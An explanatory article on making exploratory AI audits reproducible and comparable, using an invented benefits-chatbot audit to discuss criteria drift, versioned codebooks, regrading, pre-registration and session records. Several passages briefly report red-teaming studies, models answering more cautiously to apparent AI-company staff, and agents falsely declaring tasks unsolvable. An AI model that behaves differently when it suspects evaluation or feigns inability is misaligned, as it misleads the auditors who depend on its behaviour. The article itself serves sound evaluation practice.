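# Making exploratory AI audits reproducible and comparable across teams

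## What an exploratory audit is and what it means to repeat one

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system that ends in a stated conclusion for others to act on. Auditors may check a developer's claim, such as that a chatbot refuses to help with fraud. They may also compare the system's behaviour with a law, a technical standard or a plain expectation, such as that its advice be correct. Plans to govern AI increasingly rely on such audits, but Krywko reported in a September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

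Definitions of an audit differ on what auditors test against. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as an independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically tests compliance with predefined standards. Similarly, under the International Organization for Standardization's general definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces for its own industry, auditors establish how far something meets "audit criteria" and may not audit what they are responsible for. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a looser definition from a recent MIT Press book, under which auditors may test a system against claims and expectations as well as standards.

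The looser wording includes exploratory audits. An exploratory audit is an investigation of an AI system in which the auditors choose their next test, and may revise their criteria, based on what they have found. A criterion is a stated rule for deciding whether a piece of behaviour counts as a problem. On the strict reading, an exploratory audit does not qualify as an audit when it begins, because its auditors write some of the criteria along the way. What they see can also change how they interpret the criteria, a hazard known as criteria drift.

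Three parties have a stake in an audit's result. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, calls them the practitioner, who gives the conclusion; the responsible party, who answers for the information under examination; and the intended users, at least one of whom must be someone other than the responsible party. In an AI audit, the practitioner is the auditor and the responsible party is usually the developer. The intended users are whoever relies on the report, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts insurers, investors and policymakers among them. Repetition matters because of these users. A developer can fix a reported bug without knowing whether another tester would have found it, but someone deciding whether to buy the system needs to know that.

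### Two teams and a benefits chatbot

The example used throughout is invented. A company sells a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits, including SNAP, the US food-stamp programme. A state agency is considering putting the chatbot on its website and hires Team A to audit it. A legal aid charity, whose clients already use the chatbot, separately asks Team B to audit it. The teams don't see each other's work. Both have two weeks and the same charter, a short statement of what to investigate: could this chatbot's advice cause people to lose or miss out on benefits they are entitled to?

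Early on, Team A tells the chatbot that it has $10,000 in the bank and asks whether it can qualify for SNAP. The question comes from *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, an early 2025 article from Propel, a company that makes software for SNAP recipients. In it, a staff member with expertise in the programme describes using the question as a "sniff test" on one model after another. Federal policy sets an asset limit, $2,750 for most households by Propel's account, but only 13 states still imposed one, so most applicants faced no limit. Suppose the chatbot states only the federal limit. That answer matches federal policy but could well lead an eligible person not to apply. Team A logs it as a problem and adds a criterion that an answer fails if somebody who followed it would give up a benefit they could have had. It then spends the following days looking for other true statements that mislead.

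Team B starts with missed payments. It notices the chatbot inventing telephone numbers for benefit offices and investigates that. It asks about savings once, receives the same answer as Team A, checks it against federal policy and marks it correct.

Team A reports that the chatbot misleads people about eligibility. Team B reports that it is reliable on the rules but not on contact details. Both may be right, but the agency and the charity may be unable to tell from the reports why the findings differ.

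### Benchmarks, scripts and red teaming

In a scripted test, the author decides the inputs, the procedure and the scoring before running it. A benchmark is a large scripted test with a fixed set of questions that many systems can answer. Some already exist for benefits advice. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) introduced 22,066 questions and answers drawn from the UK government's website, and Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind that caseworkers receive.

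In exploratory work, the tester decides what to do next while testing. The idea comes from software testing, where *Exploratory Testing Explained* (Bach, 2003) defined it as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". Bach compares it to solving a jigsaw, where nobody could write out in advance which pieces to try together because the emerging picture changes the search. He puts scripted and exploratory testing at the two ends of a continuum, so the useful question about any piece of testing is how far, and in what respects, it is exploratory. Propel's work moved from the exploratory end toward the scripted end. The expert first asked many models all sorts of questions and took notes, which were then used to develop automated tests with set answers.

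Red teaming can be exploratory or scripted, and not all exploratory work is red teaming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines red teaming as a structured adversarial exercise in which people or automated agents try to draw harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a system. That definition describes the aim of the work, whereas "exploratory" describes how it is done. A tester who tries to coax the benefits chatbot into helping with a false claim, and changes approach after each refusal, is red teaming in an exploratory way. A program that sends ten thousand stored attack prompts is red teaming from a script. Team A's question about savings is exploratory but hardly adversarial, since any applicant might ask it.

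An audit can contain all of these. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the audit as the formal process an organisation carries out, and the benchmark or red-teaming exercise as the evaluation inside it. But the terms are used loosely. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) call their study an exploratory audit, meaning a first look at a question, although they chose all 401 prompts beforehand.

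### The case for each way of working

A fixed procedure can find only the kinds of failure that its author thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) makes this the main objection to audits with predefined criteria. In the case of the benefits chatbot, a benchmark whose answer key came from federal policy would mark the savings answer correct every time, on every system, and a perfect score would hide the fault. Bach adds that scripts become less useful with repetition, because a script that found nothing on its first run will probably find nothing on its second. That argument is weaker for chatbots than for the software he had in mind, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

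Fixed tests still have strengths that matter to outsiders. Anyone can rerun them, every system gets the same questions, and failures can be counted as a share of the questions asked. They can also reveal harmful errors. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that some chatbots gave outdated information as current and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and either mistake could cost a claimant money.

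Free exploration gives an outsider much less to check. Bach (2015), in *History of Definitions of ET*, records that under his colleague Cem Kaner's 2001 definition, an exploratory tester need not leave behind anything that would let another tester reuse the tests or a manager review the work in detail. That suits a programmer looking for bugs before a release, but it is little use to the state agency. It is also easy to read too much into numbers from such work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", with no attempt at quantification. One transcript proves that the chatbot can mislead a saver, but even forty transcripts that Team A went looking for do not show how often it happens.

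A fixed procedure is not enough to make an audit checkable. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of two models on five benchmarks and found that details of the software pipeline, which were not visible in the reported numbers, could by themselves produce its conclusions. Bach recommends scripts for work that is controversial or subject to special accountability, and a mixture of scripted and exploratory work for most other situations. An audit that a public agency will base a purchase on appears to meet both of his conditions for using scripts.

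### Reproducible, replicable, comparable

"Could somebody repeat this audit?" combines three questions. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two of them. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study that addresses the same question with its own data. The National Academies warn that some fields swap the two terms, as the Association for Computing Machinery did in its 2016 scheme.

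An audit's conclusions depend on judgement as well as computation, so the definitions need some adapting. An audit is reproducible if another team working from the same records reaches the same conclusions. It is replicable if another team that gathers its own evidence on the same system reaches similar conclusions. Two audits are comparable if a difference between their results can be attributed to the systems rather than to the audits. An audit can have any one of these properties without the others.

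An audit can be reproducible even if its conclusion doesn't hold up under new questions and its results can't be compared with another audit's. Suppose Team A keeps every transcript, its criteria and its reasons, and a third team reads the file and agrees, case by case, that the chatbot misleads people who have savings. Team B then asks the same chatbot its own questions about savings, gets good answers and concludes the opposite, because the failures A found all depended on one odd phrasing. A's failure count also can't be compared with one from an audit of a rival chatbot, because A asked more questions wherever this chatbot looked weak.

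Now suppose both teams independently find that the chatbot discourages eligible savers, and neither kept its transcripts. The finding has replicated, which is good evidence that the fault is real. But outsiders cannot trace either team's conclusion back to its evidence, and they cannot rank the chatbot against a competitor knowing only that the fault exists.

Audit results can also be comparable without being reproducible or replicable, though an example is harder to construct. Suppose Team A audits two chatbots in the same week, asks both the same questions several times, and has scorers mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. One chatbot fails twice as often as the other, on enough questions to rule out luck, so the difference comes from the chatbots. Team A then deletes the transcripts under a privacy agreement. Its scorers were also equally lenient with both chatbots,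 and when Team B gathers its own evidence on the better one, it declares that chatbot unfit, although Team A had passed it. Team A's ranking still holds, but its verdict can't be reproduced without the transcripts, and Team B's audit failed to replicate it.

### What can differ between two teams

When two audits disagree, the explanation may lie in any of eight places.

| Source of difference | How it could separate Teams A and B |
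|---|---|
| System version | The developer updates the model after A finishes and before B starts. |
| Access | A types into the public website; B sends questions through the developer's programming interface. |
| Time | B tests after a change in the benefit rules, or has two days where A had two weeks. |
| Skill | A includes a former caseworker; B consists of software testers. |
| Search path | A's first odd answer concerns savings, B's concerns telephone numbers. |
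| Criteria | A counts true but misleading answers as failures; B counts only false ones. |
| Judgement | Both teams count misleading answers, and disagree about whether this one misleads. |
| Reporting | A lists everything it tried; B describes its three worst findings. |

Model version, access method and test date often change together, which makes it hard to tell why two audits disagree. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its articles on them, and within five months it had recorded 39 major errors. Google objected that the charity had reached out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website the answers "consistently debunked" them. Full Fact replied that outsiders cannot tell which version the public is using. By the time Google retested, the charity's articles were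 online, and some chatbots had already corrected their answers by citing them. The two tests therefore differed in version, access and date, and readers cannot tell from the published exchange which of these turned errors into correct answers.

Encarnación and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of how a model is accessed. They tested what OpenAI presented as one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through both the chat website and the programming interface, with web search on and off. They ran each prompt three times in each condition, all within a week. With search off, the website's answers were less accurate on both benchmarks. The gaps between the two routes were only two or three percentage points, but switching search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points and on one benchmark reversed which route did better. Repeating a prompt under the same conditions gave inconsistent answers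 for up to 21% of prompts, so Teams A and B would still disagree on some results even if they matched on all eight counts. Answers can also depend on who is asking. Krywko describes work by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies, although the effects were small on average.

A tester's skill is hard to separate from their search path, because skill is largely the ability to choose better next steps. Bach lists many influences on that choice, including the tester's talents, the time available, rumours about the product and what happened in the previous test. Because each test influences the next, two equally able testers can take different paths after a single answer.

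Instructions also affect the search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which instructions varied, including the expertise required and the time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for different harms and levels of detail and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Examples were associated with more successful attacks, and an explicit definition of harm with fewer. Because the attacker was a language model, the size of these effects may not carry over to human auditors, but the result for definitions suggests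 that writing down the criteria can itself change what an audit finds.

Teams that agree on everything else can still differ in judgement. Propel's expert noted that a state agency, thinking of all its clients, and a legal aid lawyer, fighting for one, might want different answers to the same question. In a later Propel project, *Beyond Average*, a simulated legal aid attorney, eligibility worker and SNAP director read five invented case files, and each interpreted every file differently. The readers were written personas, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but doesn't measure it. Teams A and B start with the same disagreement, because an agency commissioned one and a legal aid charity commissioned the other.

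A reader can detect any of this only if the teams report it. Feffer and colleagues found publications that mention red teaming without describing the instructions, and they consider such results uninterpretable. If Team B's report contains only its three worst findings, the charity cannot know whether B asked about savings and was satisfied with the answers or never asked about savings.

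## Criteria that change during the audit

Team A changed its criteria during the audit. Suppose that under version 1, an answer fails if it contains a false statement about benefits. The team grades 100 transcripts of conversations with the chatbot, and 20 fail. The answer about savings is among the 80 that pass, and the team's former caseworker objects. The team therefore writes version 2, under which an answer also fails if following it would cause somebody to lose a benefit. It grades another 100 transcripts under version 2, and 35 fail. Someone who saw only the failure rates, 20% and then 35%, might conclude that the chatbot was getting worse.

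### The study that named criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check more model outputs than they can read. The developer describes criteria in plain language, and a language model turns each one into several candidate checks, which are short programs or instructions to another model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

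Nine practitioners who had already built products on language models tried it, each for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each, leaving out hashtags. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Some went back and changed earlier grades.

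Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, both in the same five participants. They wanted to add a criterion when they met a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a rule that extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing an item that wasn't one. After seeing how often the model made this mistake, both wanted the rule to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

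The proper-noun case is the worrying one for an audit. The two participants relaxed their standard because the model often failed to meet it, which may be sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first. But if auditors do this, the pass mark depends on the system they are testing. The participants would presumably have kept the stricter rule for a model that made fewer mistakes, and a comparison between the two models would then have favoured the worse one.

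One participant made the opposite mistake. They twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't believe it was bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, and they compare the process to the law, where courts keep refining a standard as cases arrive. Participants were adjusting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, so new outputs, or a new model behind the same product, could lead to further changes. The argument is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The sample was small and included only experienced developers, and participants didn't have time for enough rounds of revision to show whether the changes were slowing down. The study does show that criteria drift begins within minutes, even among people who know the technology well.

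### What later studies add

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for criteria drift in nutrition advice and mathematics teaching. Ten experts, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three model answers. The criteria drifted again. They also converged, in that all three groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in the answers once they had seen them. The researchers warn that criteria written this way, particularly by models, can overfit to flawed answers.

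The experts set some of their most useful criteria before seeing any answer. For breakfast cereals, one dietitian required recommendations with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar, a threshold that came from professional knowledge rather than from the model. This suggests that Team A's caseworker should write down what good advice looks like before opening the chatbot. Someone who takes their criteria from the answers can easily miss a fault that all the answers share, such as never mentioning state rules. Yet it is just as common for software to be designed on the opposite assumption, that users know all their criteria at the start. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several evaluation tools that require users to specify them all before they begin.

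The wording of criteria can greatly change a result. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using security reports on invented computer systems with planted flaws, so that they knew which reports were correct. A language model graded each report against a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to satisfy every check to pass. Checks written by hand passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports, while checks that a model had written for the same systems passed 2% to 8%. Swapping the grading model changed the results by only a few points.

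When models were then asked to review and improve the checks without seeing any human judgements, they added requirements that were never part of the task, such as advice on fixing the flaws, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Given a different list, the models deleted a check for omitted risks as "vague", and the catch rate for one kind of omission fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. Requiring reports to pass every check magnifies such changes, since ten checks that each independently fail 5% of good reports would together pass only about 60% of them. An audit team that asks a chatbot to tidy up its criteria could change its measured failure rate by more than an update to the system would.

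Grades can also shift while the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both rounds, without knowing it would be repeated. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that only a change of more than about 4.4 points could count as a real change of mind. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first set of ratings. The system's ideas then seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the shift in ratings of the repeated idea.

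Practice does not necessarily make graders better either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate. By the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to give credit for the number of sources rather than for whether the sources were genuine.

### Learning or moving the goalposts

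A change of criteria counts as learning if it makes the criteria better express what the audit was meant to investigate, and as moving the goalposts if it produces a result someone wants. The same edit can be either, so an outsider has to judge from the circumstances, and three questions help.

A reason for changing a criterion is much more convincing if the team records it when making the change than if it first appears in the final report, when the team already knows how the change affected the total. Team A's note could give the date, the number of the savings transcript, the caseworker's objection and the charter's phrase "lose or miss out on". Anyone can check that reason against the charter, and version 2 fits the charter better than version 1 did.

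It matters whether a change to the criteria came after a result and favored whoever proposed it. Team A widened its rule after reading an answer. Suppose instead that the developer sees a draft reporting a 34% failure rate and proposes that an answer should fail only if it would *certainly* cost the claimant money. The change may have merit, but the developer gains from it and proposed it after seeing the failure rate. Auditors have interests too, since an alarming figure gets a report noticed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 simulated versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to be pulled toward a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher who picked a version after seeing the results could have reported any of these.

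If a team changes a rule during an audit and applies the new version only to later items, its total mixes two standards. Judging the earlier items again under the new rule avoids this. It also makes it harder to change a rule just to get the desired grade on one case, because the new wording may change the grades of other cases in ways the team did not intend.

The answers can conflict, as one real case shows. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which AI agents act as airline customer-service staff, and concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. At first glance, this looks like an unfair change of criteria, because the researchers had started from tasks that nearly every agent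 failed, and removing hard tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty.

But they gave reasons: nine tasks contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The models that screened the logs did not see whether the benchmark had passed or failed each attempt, and people then checked every task by hand. The new scores covered all 13 agents, and another group had separately found many of the same faults. This is good evidence of learning, but a search that began with the agents' successes might have found tasks that they were passing wrongly.

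### A codebook with versions, and regrading

A team can start to handle changing criteria by keeping a codebook, a written list of its criteria. Each entry needs a definition, an example that passes, an example that fails, a version number and a date. When the team changes a criterion, it keeps the old wording and adds the new wording, the reason for the change and the transcript that prompted it.

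This is close to the official advice in *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* accepts that evaluators may need to refine their scoring rules after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do and excludes red teaming, but this advice does not depend on the tests being automated.

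*LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing long office tasks, prints versions 1.1 and 1.2 of its scoring rules side by side, so readers can see what changed. A language model wrote the eight rules in version 1.1. Experts replaced them with four rules and tied the score levels to things a reader can verify in the transcript, such as whether the agent created one file before another. Graders agreed more often under version 1.2.

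Before adopting a new version, the team can try it on answers whose correct grade it already knows. Asgari and colleagues built a gate that tests revised checklists against graded examples in this way. The gate also calculates how much each check contributes. If a bad report fails three checks, each gets a third of the credit for catching it. If it fails only one, that check gets all the credit, and deleting it would let the report through. Of 186 checks that models had deleted when revising checklists, 78 were the only check to catch some flaw, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report. The full gate, which also protected any check that came from human judgements, kept nine out of ten sequences of revisions within five points of their original quality. A small audit could do a simpler version by hand. Team A might keep ten good and ten bad answers that its caseworker has already judged,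 and count how many of each the new wording grades correctly.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written answers in law, recommends numbering each version of the marking scheme so that graders apply each correction to every script. Team A also numbers its versions, then regrades its first 100 transcripts under version 2 and its second 100 under version 1.

| Transcripts | Fail under version 1 | Fail under version 2 |
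|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 20 | 33 |
| Second 100 | 22 | 35 |
| All 200 | 42 | 68 |

Under either version, the two batches differ by two failures, which could easily be chance. Moving from version 1 to version 2 adds 13 failures in each batch. So of the apparent rise of 15 percentage points, 13 come from the change in criterion and 2 from differences between the transcripts. Regrading also revealed that the first batch contained 13 answers that were true but would have cost a claimant money, and Team A had passed all of them.

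These figures depend on graders giving the same transcript the same grade twice under the same rule, which the experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes doubtful. Team A can check this by mixing some old transcripts, with their grades removed, into each new batch. If those grades change but the rule's wording has not, the graders have drifted. It also helps if the people regrading don't know what result the team expects. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this precaution when people check labels assigned by an automated grader.

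### Freezing the criteria and testing on fresh evidence

After regrading, 68 of Team A's 200 transcripts, or 34%, fail under version 2. The team cannot yet treat 34% as the chatbot's general failure rate, because it used some of those transcripts to write version 2 and chose many of its questions to probe suspected weaknesses. It needs a confirmatory phase, in which it applies frozen criteria to evidence it did not use to write them.

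Freezing means the wording can't change until the count is finished, and software can enforce this. RULERS, a grading system described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), locks the scoring rules into a bundle and computes a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, goes further. It hashes its files before the first run, and its program won't start a run if the live files no longer match.

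The team should also publish its plan before it sees the results, which is called pre-registration. Pre-registration is long established in clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. In one large project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the instructions to any model used as a grader, and the rule for discarding unusable responses. They also disclose what they tried beforehand.

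Team A's plan might fit on a page. The team will draw 150 questions at random from those the state agency's helpline received last year and ask a named version of the chatbot each one once. Two named people will grade the answers under version 2 of the criterion. The team will repeat a question if the connection drops, but will keep refusals in the sample. The plan discloses that the team widened its criterion after reading 100 transcripts, and attaches both versions.

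Of the 150 answers, 51 fail, or 34%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 0.34 ± 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 150), or about 26% to 42%. Team A can now report that the chatbot fails about a third of helpline questions under version 2. This rate matches the 68 out of 200 only because the example uses convenient numbers. A search that concentrates on weak spots would normally produce a higher failure rate than a random sample. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for disagreement between graders or later updates to the chatbot.

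*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses one of the strictest designs for ensuring that evidence is fresh. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, then registered the final protocol on March 25, 2026. Their confirmatory result came from the first eligible model released after that date, so nobody could have seen that model's results before the protocol was registered. They labelled their results on five later models exploratory.

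*Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026), a study of automated scoring methods, froze four criteria for success and retrained its system from new random starting points for the confirmatory run, but it used the same 498 documents in both phases. The researchers acknowledge that this tests whether the result holds when the system is retrained, but not whether it would hold on newly collected data.

Auditors can also use up fresh evidence without meaning to. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, a language model sorts transcripts of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks by whether the agent refused. While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable. They rewrote the definition of "indirect refusal" to include these, then compared the grader with the same validation set again. Rewriting the definition was sensible, and the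 example is meant to teach the procedure, but the second comparison can't show that the new definition works on transcripts nobody has read. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on a set that played no part in refining the rules. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tests how often AI agents do damage, sets itself a stricter rule. If the researchers repair their testing software after running a model reserved for the final test, that model no longer counts, and they must start again with another. By the same logic, if Team A edits version 2 after reading forty of the 150 answers, those forty become exploratory and the team has to draw replacements.

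### What it costs, and the danger of freezing too early

Team A graded 200 transcripts, regraded each under the other version, and then graded 150 more. At three minutes each, those 550 gradings took 27.5 hours of a two-week audit. The team could have saved 100 gradings by not regrading the second batch, since putting everything under version 2 is enough for a consistent total. But a version 3 would mean regrading all 200, and halving the width of the interval would take about 600 new transcripts instead of 150. Record-keeping also takes time. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered audit of evaluation methods, logged 147 amendments and halted four defective launches.

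Some of this work is unnecessary if nobody needs a rate. If the agency only wants to know whether the chatbot *can* mislead people who have savings, the one transcript is enough. The confirmatory phase is worth doing when somebody will compare the rate with a threshold, an earlier audit or a rival product.

Pre-registration may also achieve little when tests take so little effort to run. A team could explore in private, find a version of the test that gives the answer it likes, and register that version as though it were the first. Vaccaro replies that this ease of testing also makes an undisclosed search easy, and that requiring teams to disclose earlier trials makes deception riskier, though a dishonest team can still lie. Exploratory auditors are in a slightly better position because they have no reason to hide that they explored first.

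The more serious objection is that teams freeze their criteria too early. If Team A had frozen version 1 on the first morning, it could have run a flawless confirmatory phase, reported a failure rate of roughly 20%, and never mentioned savings. Some reporting standards encourage early freezing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing AI tests, asks whether the developers of a test publicly registered its design before building it, or at least before finishing it. An exploratory audit can meet that standard for its confirmatory phase but not for the earlier work. If Shankar and colleagues are right that criteria never fully settle, any freeze is premature in some respect.

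The team should therefore be modest about what the frozen count means, but it can still report what else it sees. Suppose that while grading the 150 fresh answers, Team A notices the chatbot telling people to phone an office before applying, which delays their claims by weeks. Version 2 covers advice that makes people give up a benefit, and the graders had not thought about delay. The team should still report 51 failures out of 150, as it promised. It can describe the delays separately, say how many it noticed, label the finding exploratory, and draft a version 3 for the next audit. Vaccaro recommends the same for unplanned discoveries in general, and argues that they become more credible when a registered follow-up confirms them.

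Team A still has to choose when to freeze the codebook, and if it chooses after looking at the running total, it could again adjust the criteria to suit the results. Vaccaro's template allows studies in stages if the researchers set the rule for moving from one stage to the next in advance. Team A could decide on its first day to freeze the codebook once 50 transcripts in a row have required no change to it, or at the end of the eighth working day, whichever comes first. It needs the deadline because it may never reach 50 in a row.

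## Session records from exploratory software testing

Team A's codebook shows how the team judged the chatbot's answers, but not why the team asked those questions, how long it spent on savings, or what else it noticed but did not pursue. Software testers have long had the same problem. TechWell's *Exploratory Testing with Session-Based Test Management* (2015), the notice for a half-day course, says that project managers often dismiss exploratory testing because they assume it is not reproducible, measurable or accountable.

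The course taught a method that James Bach, who wrote the 2003 definition of exploratory testing, had developed with his brother Jonathan about fifteen years earlier. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Jonathan Bach (2000) described how they ran a team that tested a large, complex product at short notice for a demanding client. Jonathan needed to know every day what the team had tested and found. When he asked, some testers gave him detailed notes, and others said little more than "I tested stuff".

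### Sessions and session sheets

The brothers divided the work into sessions. A session is "an uninterrupted block of reviewable, chartered test effort". During a session the tester takes no calls, reads no email and attends no meetings. The charter gives the session a mission, such as a function to analyse or a kind of problem to look for. The work is reviewable because the tester writes a report, called a session sheet, that a third party can examine. A normal session lasts about 90 minutes, a short one about 45 and a long one up to two hours. Jonathan Bach expected each tester to complete three sessions a day, but over two months his testers averaged two because they spent about 61% of their working time outside sessions.

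He printed one of his own sheets, from a short session on a map program. It begins with the charter: "Analyze MapMaker's View menu functionality and report on areas of potential risk." Keywords for the areas covered come next, followed by the tester's name, the date and the starting time. The notes list the menu items he tried and five risks he thought of. Under "bugs" he recorded, among other things, that the program asked for its second CD when that CD was already in the drive. The sheet also has a place to name any data files, but he had none.

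A separate "issues" heading is for questions about the testing or the project. The tester's first issue was "How do I know what details should show up at what zoom levels?" He had no criterion for judging what he saw. Team A had the same difficulty with the savings answer. An "issues" heading lets a tester record this kind of difficulty before the team has decided on a rule.

The sheet also has a task breakdown, in which the tester estimates how much of the session went to each of three tasks. Test design and execution means looking for problems. Bug investigation and reporting begins when the tester sees something that might be a problem. Session set-up covers whatever makes the other two possible, including reading manuals, configuring equipment and writing the sheet. The split matters because investigating bugs leaves less time for testing. A tester who reports half testing and half bug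 investigation could have tested twice as much if there had been no bugs to investigate. Similarly, an audit team that finds a serious fault on its first day may cover fewer topics than a team that finds nothing.

Testers also estimate how much of their time they spent on the charter and how much on "opportunity", meaning anything outside it. Jonathan Bach encouraged testers to leave the charter when they came across something that looked important.

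After the session, the tester and the test manager hold a short debriefing. They go through the sheet and five questions, whose headings spell PROOF:

- **Past:** what happened during the session?
- **Results:** what did the tester achieve?
- **Obstacles:** what got in the way of good testing?
- **Outlook:** what still needs doing?
- **Feelings:** how does the tester feel about all this?

The testers wrote their sheets in a fixed text format so that a program could read them. The program ran about eighty checks on each sheet's syntax and consistency, including whether every data file named on the sheet was in the right folder. It then compiled tables of bugs, issues and time spent, sorted by tester, day or area of the product. If the client questioned a summary, the team could bring up every sheet on a given feature in about five seconds.

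These tables let a team plan its sessions without planning the individual tests. In Jonathan Bach's example, a team has time for 200 sessions in four weeks, on a product with 25 areas and two new versions a week. That allows one session per area per version. Similarly, two testers on an audit team who each complete two sessions a day will complete 40 in a two-week audit. If their report gives the number of sessions on each topic, a reader can distinguish a topic that had ten sessions and no findings from one that nobody looked at.

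### Where the records go wrong

The printed example contains a mistake, though one of the method's inventors completed it and a magazine published it as a model for others. The entries for its three tasks are 65, 25 and 20, which add up to 110. They should add up to 100, because testers are supposed to estimate the percentage of their time spent on each task. The numbers can't be minutes, since a short session lasts about 45 minutes. Overlapping tasks don't explain the excess either, because under the team's rules a tester who sets up equipment while testing counts only the testing.

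A program could catch the error by adding the three numbers, but normalising them could hide it. Jonathan Bach explains that the figures were normalised so that data from different sheets could be combined. If that meant dividing each figure by the sheet's total, the 65 became 59% in the summary tables, where it would look ordinary. If the tester had written 55, 25 and 20, the sheet would have passed any check on the total but might still have been wrong about how he spent his time.

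He acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. A persuasive tester could slant the sheets and then persuade the manager to accept them in the debriefing. A confused or biased manager could also distort the figures. Some testers are far more productive than others, so the same number of sessions can represent different amounts of testing. The program counted a session with two testers as two sessions, to avoid discouraging people from working together. An outsider who didn't know this would overestimate how much the team had covered.

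When the team tried working without debriefings, the sheets were poor and the metrics meaningless. Jonathan Bach writes that without debriefings, sheets degrade into "rambling ransom notes or vaguely technical haiku". Testers evidently filled in the sheets well only when they expected someone to ask about them. An outsider who receives completed sheets should therefore find out who debriefed the testers, how soon after the session, and whether anyone corrected a sheet as a result.

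When a tester spent nearly the whole session on opportunity, the team's manager rewrote the charter to match. The original charter could go back in the pile for a later session. This kept the records accurate about the work done, which was what the manager wanted to know, but the practice is harder to accept in an audit. Suppose Team A plans a session on missed payments, its tester spends the time on savings, and the lead rewrites the charter. Unless somebody runs the missed-payments session later, the file shows a completed session on savings and no trace of the one originally planned. An audit team should keep the original charter beside the amended one, just as it keeps old versions of its codebook.

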